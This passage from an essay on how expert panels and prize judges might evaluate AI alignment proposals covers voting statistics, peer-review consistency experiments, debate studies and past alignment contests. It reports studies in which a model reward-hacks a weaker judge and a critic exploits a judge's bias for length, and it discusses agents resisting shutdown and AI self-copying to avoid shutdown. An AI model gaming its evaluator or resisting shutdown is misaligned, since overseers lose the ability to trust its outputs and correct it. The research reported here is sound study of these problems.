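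In a made-up example, the evidence is good for 80 percent of questions, and each judge gets 90 percent of those right. The evidence is misleading for the other 20 percent, and each judge gets only 30 percent of those right. A single judge is right 78 percent of the time overall, and a majority of five is right about 83 percent of the time. Adding judges beyond five makes the panel less accurate. A panel of thousands would be right 80 percent of the time, because it would almost always be right when the evidence was good and wrong when it was misleading.

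### How likely an accepted proposal is to work

A funder or developer needs to know how likely an accepted proposal is to work, which depends on what share of all the submitted proposals work. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't measure this. If only 1 percent of proposals work, a judge who rejects every one is right 99 percent of the time but never identifies one that works.

The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. Of 10,000 proposals, 100 work. Each judge accepts 80 percent of the working proposals and 10 percent of the failing ones. In the first four rows, the judges make their mistakes independently. In the last two, all five judges share the same opinion in 20 percent of cases, and that opinion is as accurate as one judge's.

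| Rule | Working proposals accepted (of 100) | Failing proposals accepted (of 9,900) | Chance that an accepted proposal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Two judges, who must agree | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Majority of five | 94 | 85 | 53% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1 | over 99% |
| Majority of five, sometimes sharing one opinion | 91 | 266 | 26% |
| All five, sometimes sharing one opinion | 42 | 198 | 18% |

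One judge rejects 90 percent of the failing proposals, but so many proposals fail that they still make up most of what the judge accepts. Five independent judges who must all agree to accept a proposal almost never accept one that fails, but they also reject two thirds of the proposals that work.

The shared opinions weaken the unanimity rule most. Five independent judges almost never all accept a failing proposal, so nearly every failing proposal that passes does so because the judges share a mistake, which requiring all five votes can't prevent. When the judges do think independently, the rule still blocks working proposals, since a single doubter is enough to reject one. An accepted proposal is therefore less likely to work under the unanimity rule than under the majority rule, whereas the reverse is true if the judges are always independent.

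Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much either. If the judges share one opinion in a fifth of cases, a proposal accepted by majority vote has at most about a 33 percent chance of working, however large the panel. A proposal is more likely to work if two independent judges must both accept it. This favours requiring both Yudkowsky and Christiano to accept a plan, provided that their mistakes are independent. However, in this example they would reject 36 percent of the working proposals.

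All these results depend on the invented figure of 1 working proposal in 100. If 1 in 10 worked, a single judge's acceptance would mean a 47 percent chance of success instead of 7 percent. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will disagree about that figure, so they can interpret the same vote very differently.

### Voting on the reasons or on the plan

A panel's organisers also have to decide what the judges vote on. Suppose three judges are assessing iterated amplification. They agree that the first model is aligned, and that the plan works if and only if amplification and distillation both preserve alignment. They vote as follows.

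| | Amplification preserves alignment | Distillation preserves alignment | The plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The plan therefore passes if the organisers ask only about the premises and infer the conclusion from the majority's answers, but fails if they ask only about the plan.

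List and Pettit (2002) discuss this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A court might have to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the outcome could depend on whether the court counted votes on those two questions or on the final verdict. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Two workers accept any given condition for doing so, but all three oppose the sacrifice because each rejects a different condition. The same could happen with the three assumptions of iterated amplification that Yudkowsky doubted. If each of three judges doubted a different one, every assumption would pass by two votes to one, but the panel would unanimously reject the plan.

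Changing how the votes are counted won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat the judges equally, apply the same rule to each proposition using only the votes on that proposition, and always produce consistent answers. The organisers have to give up at least one of these requirements, for example by announcing in advance that the votes on the premises will decide the conclusion.

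Whether a panel votes on a plan's premises or on the plan itself affects how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 80 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. If both premises are true, the panel accepts the plan 80 percent of the time when it votes on the premises and 70 percent when it votes on the plan. If exactly one premise is false, it wrongly accepts the plan 9 percent and 7 percent of the time, respectively. Voting on the premises therefore lets through more sound plans and more flawed ones, which might suit a funder looking for promising work better than a developer deciding whether to rely on a plan.

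List and Pettit consider only yes-or-no judgements. Judges who think in probabilities can run into a similar problem even when they all agree. If they all think that each of the plan's two premises is 70 percent likely, and that the premises are independent, they will all vote for both premises but against the plan, because they give it only a 49 percent chance of working. The organisers would see the reason if they asked each judge for a probability for each premise and for the whole plan. The plan's author could also see from those answers which premise the judges found weakest.

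### Two committees reading the same papers

Even when nobody knows the right answer, organisers can test whether a second panel would reach the same verdict as the first. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference, has done this twice. In 2014 its programme chairs sent 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Cortes and Lawrence later traced inconsistent decisions to subjectivity in the reviewers' scores.

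The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 882 papers that two committees had each reviewed without knowing about the other. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 percent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, 50.6 percent would have been rejected if the other committee had decided. The 2014 results were similar, with disagreement on 26 percent of papers.

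For comparison, each committee accepted about 22.7 percent of the papers. Two committees that accepted that share at random would disagree on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 percent,

so the real committees removed only about a third of the disagreement that pure chance would produce. Some of what remained concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues made allowance for decisions that the area chairs had marked as close, the disagreement fell to 16 percent. On the other hand, they counted 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews as agreements. Leaving those out raises the original figure from 23 to about 27 percent.

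On 24 papers, everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject. Someone who saw only one committee's unanimous vote would have thought the case was clear.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. An alignment prize with one or two winners is even more selective if its judges pick the best entries instead of checking whether any entry meets a fixed standard.

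The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a "fatal flaw". In two cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Christiano made a similar distinction in alignment when he called Wei Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive. Critics can agree that a problem is real and still disagree about how much it undermines the work as a whole.

These experiments measured how consistent the committees' decisions were, without knowing which decisions were correct. If there was a right decision on each paper, at least one committee was wrong whenever the two disagreed. They disagreed on 23 percent of papers, so their average error rate was at least half that, or 11.5 percent. The experiments put no upper limit on the error rate, because two committees that agree may both be wrong.

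The results apply most directly to panels that judge whether an entry is good work. Conference reviewers are unpaid volunteers, and a well-funded panel could spend much longer on each entry. But many conference papers report experiments, which give reviewers firmer evidence than an argument about a future system does, so it would be surprising if alignment judges who spent the same amount of time agreed more often.

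### Forecasters who tried to understand each other

The two NeurIPS committees worked separately, so they couldn't persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which people who disagreed did talk. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. A forecasting tournament in 2022 had revealed large differences between generalist forecasters and specialists over the main threats to humanity. The institute wanted to know why they differed over AI, so it brought together 22 generalist forecasters and specialists in April and May 2023.

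The participants concerned about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the study.

In odds, the concerned group's estimate of a catastrophe is 1 to 4 and the sceptics' is about 1 to 830. To move someone from the sceptics' estimate to the concerned group's, evidence would have to be roughly 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The corresponding factor for Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates of how likely alignment is to scale well was 4.5.

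The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could narrow their disagreement. A leading one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about one percentage point of a 20-point gap. Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar problem with their Olympiad bet. Questions that can be settled soon may be too far from the real disagreement to change anyone's mind.

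The groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer time limit. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm included major declines in population or well-being as well as extinction. A panel could therefore look deeply divided or fairly united depending on how the question is worded.

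Nobody will know who was right about 2100 for a long time, so the study can't show which group was better at judging. It wasn't about any particular alignment proposal, but it matters here because people's views about how dangerous AI is affect where they put the burden of proof. If a panel's organisers picked judges from both groups, a majority vote could depend on how many they invited from each, and a few weeks of discussion might not change that.

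*Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025) came out in *Risk Analysis* more than two years after the study. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had taken part, about 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that neither had, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in this last group said they had learned from their joint studies when each side's intuition held. Alignment researchers could hope for similar progress on testable questions, such as how well people can split up a task, but they would need an experiment whose results both sides accept.

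### Judges who hear both sides

Experiments on debate use questions with known answers. Researchers often compare a debate between two AI systems with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. The comparison is useful for designing a panel, because a judge who reads only an author's case for a plan is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had people with differing beliefs judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. After a debate, the human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.5 percent for language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

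*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 participants on scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. They chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change.

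The improvement is large, but the judges were still wrong about two times in five after hearing a very capable model defend the truth, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Confident judges were more reliable. Only 28 percent rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but 75 percent of those were right. A panel that lets its judges abstain might therefore give fewer but better verdicts if alignment experts are also more often right when they feel sure, which nobody has the records to check.

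How each side presents its case can also affect the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers altered one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include fallacies or rely on whatever the reader had seen first. On average, this moved the verdict 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only alterations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so alterations not selected this way might have had a smaller effect.

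Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of this difference may come from some stories being easier than others. If the effect is real, a vote won't remove it, because every judge hears the speeches in the same order. A majority of five otherwise independent judges would be right about 73 percent of the time when the truth came first and 33 percent when it came second. The average is 53 percent, hardly better than the 52 percent for a single judge. Organisers could counter this bias by giving half the judges the speeches in the opposite order.

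### What a critic adds

An alignment panel might consult a critic before it votes, and experiments with AI judges suggest when that is worthwhile. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models mark stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The researchers knew which answers were correct because a computer could check them. Adding a critic improved the marking for three of the five pairs of models tested, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

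In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked far less for itself once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their results bear on the suggestion that Yudkowsky and Christiano advise a panel of better-known judges. A judge can test a critic's claim about a program by running through an example. The judge may have no way to test a claim about how a future system will behave, and would have to rely on the adviser's word.

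Authors can also learn what a judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematical problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model soon earned more reward while getting fewer answers right, because it had learned to convince the judge. When they also trained a critic to attack each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained with the correct answers.

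The critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, since the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. A prize panel faces a milder version of this problem if it talks to entrants during the contest about what it would count as progress, as the 2022 majority-vote proposal required. Honest entrants learn from those conversations what the judges want to see, but everyone also learns which arguments the judges find persuasive.

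In all these experiments, the researchers could tell when the judges were wrong because somebody knew the answer or could compute it. They can't check judges this way on an alignment proposal. The debates were also mostly short and about narrow questions, so they hardly tested judges on the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

### Voting, discussion and shared mistakes

Carro and colleagues also used their data to test whether groups did better than their members. After reading a debate, groups of people voting by simple majority were right 62.5 percent of the time. Giving more weight to confident votes raised this to 65.3 percent. They report gains of nearly 20 points for both methods, but most of that came from the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61 percent of the time after reading a debate, so the vote itself added between one and four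 points.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Experts who spent weeks on a proposal might teach each other more, but organisers shouldn't assume that a panel will vote better because it has met. They could collect the judges' votes before and after the meeting to see who changed sides.

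Carro and colleagues tried larger panels with AI judges. They instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, so the results show how a group handles disagreement, not how accurate models normally are. When every judge was a copy of the same model, increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference. Requiring three copies to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority gave way 54 percent of the time, and judges in the majority only 5 percent. Another danger of requiring judges to discuss a proposal until they all agree, then, is that the final vote may hide some judges' doubts.

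Mixed panels did better than panels of identical judges. When seven judges came from a pool of five models and had different invented backgrounds, discussion raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Judges in the minority on these panels gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, while those on panels of identical judges gave up correct answers more often.

Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI systems that mark written answers against a list of criteria. The researchers collected cases in which one of these systems was confident and wrong, then had three large language models mark the same answers. The median verdict repeated the mistake in 82 of 83 cases. A jury of models did not do significantly better than its best single member on any of the datasets. The researchers counted a verdict as wrong if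 it differed from the dataset's label, but when every judge disagrees with the label, the label may be wrong. Someone can check this by marking the written answer again, but can't do the same for a plan whose outcome nobody has seen.

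## What judges did in contests for alignment work

Since 2017, funders have run several contests for alignment work, with cash prizes awarded by judges. The results show what the judges rewarded, often with their explanations, but not how often they were right. Most contests offered prizes for progress on a problem, and two funders asked for arguments that might change their own minds. No contest required judges to certify that a proposal would work.

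### The AI Alignment Prize

*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 of Christiano's money for new, publicly posted work "advancing understanding of AI alignment". Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. When a reader asked about a paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought, the organisers said it could qualify. They published no scoring scheme and said only that they would judge entries subjectively, with Christiano making the final decision.

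More than 40 entries arrived in two months, and the judges raised the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) gave a short reason for each of the six awards. The first prize, $5,000, went to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for classifying the ways things can go wrong when someone optimises for a proxy instead of the real goal. The idea was already well known, but the judges thought the new breakdown was very valuable. The other five winners received $2,000 each. One of them, John Maxwell, had proposed a way of building friendly AI. The judges wrote that they "aren't fans" of his overall proposal but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing, so he would probably have won nothing if they had been voting on whether his plan would work.

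Garrabrant had trouble choosing which of four posts to enter in the second round. The more important he thought a post's insight was, the fewer votes it had received from readers. He suggested several explanations, including that important insights may be harder to follow and that the pattern was noise. One reader had voted for three of the posts but not the fourth, because he doubted its advice. The other three defined concepts without recommending anything, which he found easier to endorse. The judges accepted all four posts as a single entry, so they didn't have to choose among them. This evidence is limited and comes from readers rather than judges, but it fits the idea that people agree more easily that work is useful than that its recommendation is right.

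Another reader asked for a list of every entry. An organiser declined, because much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Many entrants had posted links publicly, but outsiders had no complete list they could use to compare the winners with the rejected entries.

*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* reports that entries fell over the four rounds, from 40 to 37, 12 and then 10, with 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical research agenda. They liked that she explained her choice of problems concretely enough for other people to argue about it productively. In the fourth, they paid out $20,000 and then closed the contest because participation kept falling. They also thought it lacked prestige and took up a lot of their time.

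The share of entries that won a prize rose from 15 percent in the first round to 40 percent in the last. Later entries may have been better on average, but judges who divide a fixed sum among the best entries will also reward a larger share when fewer people enter. A prize in one round therefore doesn't necessarily reflect the same standard as a prize in another.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, two contests launched in late 2022, set narrower questions and offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional answer. One was about goal misgeneralization, which happens when an AI stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to ensure that powerful AI systems let people shut them down. Entrants could define either problem more precisely, give a new example or point out a new difficulty, without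 having to solve it. The organisers mainly wanted to attract people who had never done alignment research, and asked for only 500 words.

An early version of the rules, which the organisers later replaced, allotted 25 percent of the marks to understanding a core problem, 50 percent to explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced the field, and 25 percent to explaining the proposal's limitations. No marks depended on the proposal being correct. About ten students would mark the entries without knowing who wrote them, and any that scored at least 85 out of 100 would go to about five senior judges. An entry with full marks for understanding and limitations would need only 35 of the 50 marks for the proposal itself to reach the senior judges.

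The four judges named on the contest's website were Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Nate Soares of MIRI, the independent researcher John Wentworth, and Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge. A commenter named Jan thought the panel could judge the contest well but would look very weird to machine learning researchers. By his quick count, the four had one first-author paper between them at the field's top conferences. He expected outsiders to conclude that people with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend couldn't find a single senior researcher willing to take their ideas seriously.

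Sam Bowman of New York University agreed. He thought the judgments would probably be fair, but that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He was helping to run another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and said it at least partly reduced these concerns by using more precise criteria, a larger and more varied panel, and extra outside reviewers.

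The organisers replied that they had chosen judges mainly for their ability to evaluate work on these two problems, which few researchers had thought about in depth. Langosco was the first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares was the first author of an early paper on corrigibility. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were better, all else being equal, but said that many of the core problems weren't yet defined well enough to write such criteria. They also said that several machine learning researchers had given feedback before the launch and hadn't called the panel extremely weird. Jan wasn't convinced, and guessed that more than 60 percent of his own lab would react as he had described.

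Jan and the organisers could both have been right, because the best judges of a problem may still fail to persuade outsiders. The organisers could accept that limitation because they wanted to find new researchers, but Riggs's plan to convince a thousand sceptics would have failed.

Another commenter, who had worked on corrigibility for years, associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat a less radical entry. He offered to join the panel. He thought researchers had already mostly solved the technical side of corrigibility and that the large open problem was getting companies to use the solutions, and he listed several papers with mathematical proofs. Readers who replied doubted that the proofs covered the hard cases. One thought that a powerful AI would have to search for ways to reach its goals, and that some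 of the listed designs avoided the problem by leaving out this search. If the commenter had joined the panel, it would have had one judge who thought the technical problem was mostly solved and others who thought hardly anyone had made progress on it.

### What the judges praised

The contests drew 118 submissions. The AI Alignment Awards gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and published a judge's comment on each. The organisers had said they would pay larger amounts only for exceptional work, so the judges evidently found nothing close to the $100,000 standard.

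Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a paper on why a model might learn a goal that only correlates with the intended one. Wentworth praised his unusually strong grasp of this issue but wrote that the proposal itself "isn't particularly promising", which Ruthenis had also recognised. Wentworth called the main idea in another winning entry interesting and new to him, though the paper hardly developed it technically. Ngo described a third as rough but said its ideas could be promising with further investigation.

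The largest award went to Elliott Thornley. He proved two theorems that together imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. He looked for an assumption behind the theorems that designers could safely drop, and proposed training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which someone presses the button at different times. Soares liked how Thornley had broken the problem into smaller assumptions and called the entry "a great start", but wanted it to be much more concise and to explore some of the consequences in more depth. Thornley described his training method as speculative and expected to find more limitations.

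Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable requirements conflict. First, when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should choose the one with the higher expected value. Second, the agent should prefer one action to another if it leads to a better result both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't. An agent that breaks the second requirement might accept a worse result just to change its chance of being shut down. The invented numbers below illustrate the conflict.

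| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not shut down | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

The first requirement makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C, because 11 is better than 10 and 1 is better than 0. It also makes the agent prefer D to A in the same way. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever action it picks, it would rather have taken another.

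Soares expected this result to be useful for analysing other people's proposals, since a judge can ask which requirement a plan gives up and how its author justifies that. Anyone can check the proof, so judges had little reason to disagree about whether it was correct. But the result is not a plan for making an AI safe, and Snyder didn't claim that the shutdown problem can't be solved.

Another prize shows how small the field was. Ethan Perez, an adviser to the contest, co-wrote a winning paper on using language models to write tests of other models, so the organisers gave the money only to his three co-authors.

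### A contest with a pass mark

ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda, the research programme for which Kosoy had won in 2018. Entrants had until October 2023 to contribute to the mathematical theory of one of the listed topics. This requirement meant the judges would have definite results to examine, but they still had to decide what counted as substantial.

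The organiser would choose three finalists, and four judges would then score each one from 0 to 4. The finalist with the highest total would win the main prize if that total was at least 12 out of 16. If no finalist reached 12, ALTER would keep the money. The AI Alignment Prize had no such fixed standard.

Adding up the scores gives each judge some power to block an entry, but less than under a unanimity rule. An entry with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 passes, so one judge can't veto an entry the other three consider outstanding. But if two judges give it 1, its total can't exceed 10 and it fails. Four scores of 3 also add up to 12, so four fairly impressed judges produce the same total as three enthusiasts and one complete sceptic. ALTER said it would announce the winner but keep the scores private, so outsiders couldn't tell these two cases apart.

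A pass mark also doesn't guarantee that judges are responding to quality. If four judges picked every score at random, an entry would reach 12 about 11 percent of the time, because 70 of the 625 possible combinations total at least 12. With three finalists, at least one would pass about 30 percent of the time. Nobody expects judges to score at random, but the calculation shows why organisers might want to know whether a second panel would give similar scores.

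### Contests to change a funder's mind

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set a criterion that was easier to state. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed the probabilities behind the fund's spending on AI and offered money to anyone who could change them. For example, the fund gave a 15 percent chance that, if people developed AGI by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its future potential. An analysis that moved this figure to 7 percent or 35 percent would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 percent or above 75 percent would win $1.5 million. The smaller prize required evidence strong enough to divide the odds by about 2.3 or multiply them by about 3.

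The fund's staff would decide whether an entry had changed their minds. They recognised that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit that this was a mistake, so a forecasting company called Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied someone one of the largest prizes, that person could still receive at least $200,000. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, and described them as a jury of smart and impartial laypeople.

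The superforecasters could only add awards, so they could correct a judge who was too reluctant to pay but not one who was too easily persuaded. This arrangement was never properly tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest ended, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder, ran its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 from 135 submissions. One went to *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Of the awards discussed here, this one comes closest to endorsing a claim that a method is safe, but Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that the judges didn't agree with every argument or conclusion in the winning entries. They sometimes liked an entry because it argued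 clearly for a position they rejected. Schukraft could also easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy. Before the contest, a critic had asked for a broader panel because the organisation's views on AI were strong and unusual. An organiser answered that they had considered outside judges but wanted entries to change their own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view. One defender of this decision added that outside judges might reward an argument that the staff found unpersuasive, which wouldn't help the staff. The critic replied that the organisers should decide whether they wanted arguments that Open Philanthropy found compelling or arguments that really were compelling. He thought that like-minded judges would mostly confirm what they already believed.

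Some evidence for that worry came later, in the comments on the winners' announcement. Schukraft wrote that he didn't think the entries had moved the judges' views "a ton", even though most of the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. The entries may have been unconvincing, or the judges may have been hard to convince. An outside panel could have helped distinguish these explanations, although its members would have brought their own opinions about AI.

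### Grants for work that isn't finished

Grant panels choose research before anyone has done it. UK AISI, the institute where Bowkis and several of her colleagues work, funds research through its Alignment Project. One first-round grant pays for a larger test of a training method whose results should be easier to anticipate. The researchers will examine whether developers can use the method to steer a model towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

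Judges who disagree about whether a method will work can still vote for the same grant if they agree that the question matters and that the researchers have a good way to study it.

### Very large prizes without a question

In 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied a prize on the scale Riggs had in mind, between $10 million and $1 billion. The study's author spent only about 16 hours on it and called the conclusions very preliminary. The main obstacle was the lack of "a Billion Dollar Question", or even a set of million-dollar ones. Successful prizes had often been for engineering problems with a clear point of victory, such as finding a ship's longitude at sea, so the author thought prizes suited experimental work better than alignment theory.

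The study warned organisers against telling entrants that they would win if "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work". The author credited this point to Mark Xu, Christiano's colleague. If entrants can't tell what a winning proposal would require, they may not enter, and may not accept the result if they do.

Its suggested remedy was to wait for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accepted, that the intended entrants liked, and that a strong sceptic had tried to find flaws in. The first condition is hard to meet because researchers who disagree about whether a plan would work often disagree about which difficulties it has to overcome. Getting them to agree on the question might therefore take much of the same argument as getting them to agree on the plan. The study also cited an estimate that at most five people were systematically comparing alignment research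 agendas, which someone would have to do before choosing a question worth a billion dollars.

In a separate online discussion about a prize for solving the whole alignment problem, one participant proposed a tournament that wouldn't need an agreed question. One person would propose a way to build friendly AI, a second would try to show that it wouldn't work, and a third would judge. After watching several exchanges, each judge would rank the proposers and, separately, the critics. This would produce winners without a definition of success, but the winning plan might only be the best of several bad ones.

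### How the Clay institute avoids a contested vote

People who want a large alignment prize often point to the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* shows that its judges have a much smaller job than an alignment panel would, because most of the checking happens before they consider a solution. The institute doesn't accept submissions. It considers a solution only after a suitable refereed journal or other approved outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.

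The institute can judge whether mathematicians accept a solution by looking at how independent researchers discuss it in papers and at conferences, and what awards they give it. If it thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. The committee reports to the institute, which makes the final decision. If the institute can't decide whether a solution is correct, it can choose not to make an award. It would then reconsider only if new information appeared and another two years passed.

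The committee therefore meets only after the field has mostly stopped arguing. Researchers have had more than two years to examine iterated amplification but haven't generally accepted it, so under rules like these no committee would vote on it. Copying the rules would protect a funder from announcing a false solution, but wouldn't help it resolve a dispute between experts.

The institute also keeps its deliberations secret, normally for 50 years, and doesn't explain its decisions to authors. Mathematicians can put up with this because they have already examined the proof for themselves. Entrants to an alignment contest would have much less reason to accept an unexplained rejection.

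### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its internal systems had proved that it can. OpenAI posted a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the computer check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though they still had to examine it further.

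Under the Clay rules, the two-year wait for a prize starts only when a qualifying outlet publishes the claimed proof, so the institute can't make an award before September 2028. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI said it wouldn't seek the prize. Nobody can apply for it, so mathematicians' reaction to the proof will matter more than whether OpenAI wants it.

Their examination has already revealed a problem Lean couldn't detect. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably isn't fatal, but it means someone who reads the paper isn't reading the argument the computer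 checked.

The institute may also have to decide who deserves credit. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a flow can break down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported soon afterwards that nobody outside their team had checked the claim. The Clay rules let the institute divide a prize or recognise earlier work that a solution depended on.

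OpenAI also said in October that a model had solved the first part of the Millennium problem about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, and it chose five outside physicists to assess the proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the statement proved in Lean was the right one, but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI hadn't released the written proof, so people outside the panel had to rely on the published code.

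The physicists could certify an argument they didn't fully understand because software had checked the steps. They only had to decide whether the formal statement matched the problem. In alignment, experts often disagree about that question, as in the dispute over the off-switch game.

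## Narrower problems and tiered challenges

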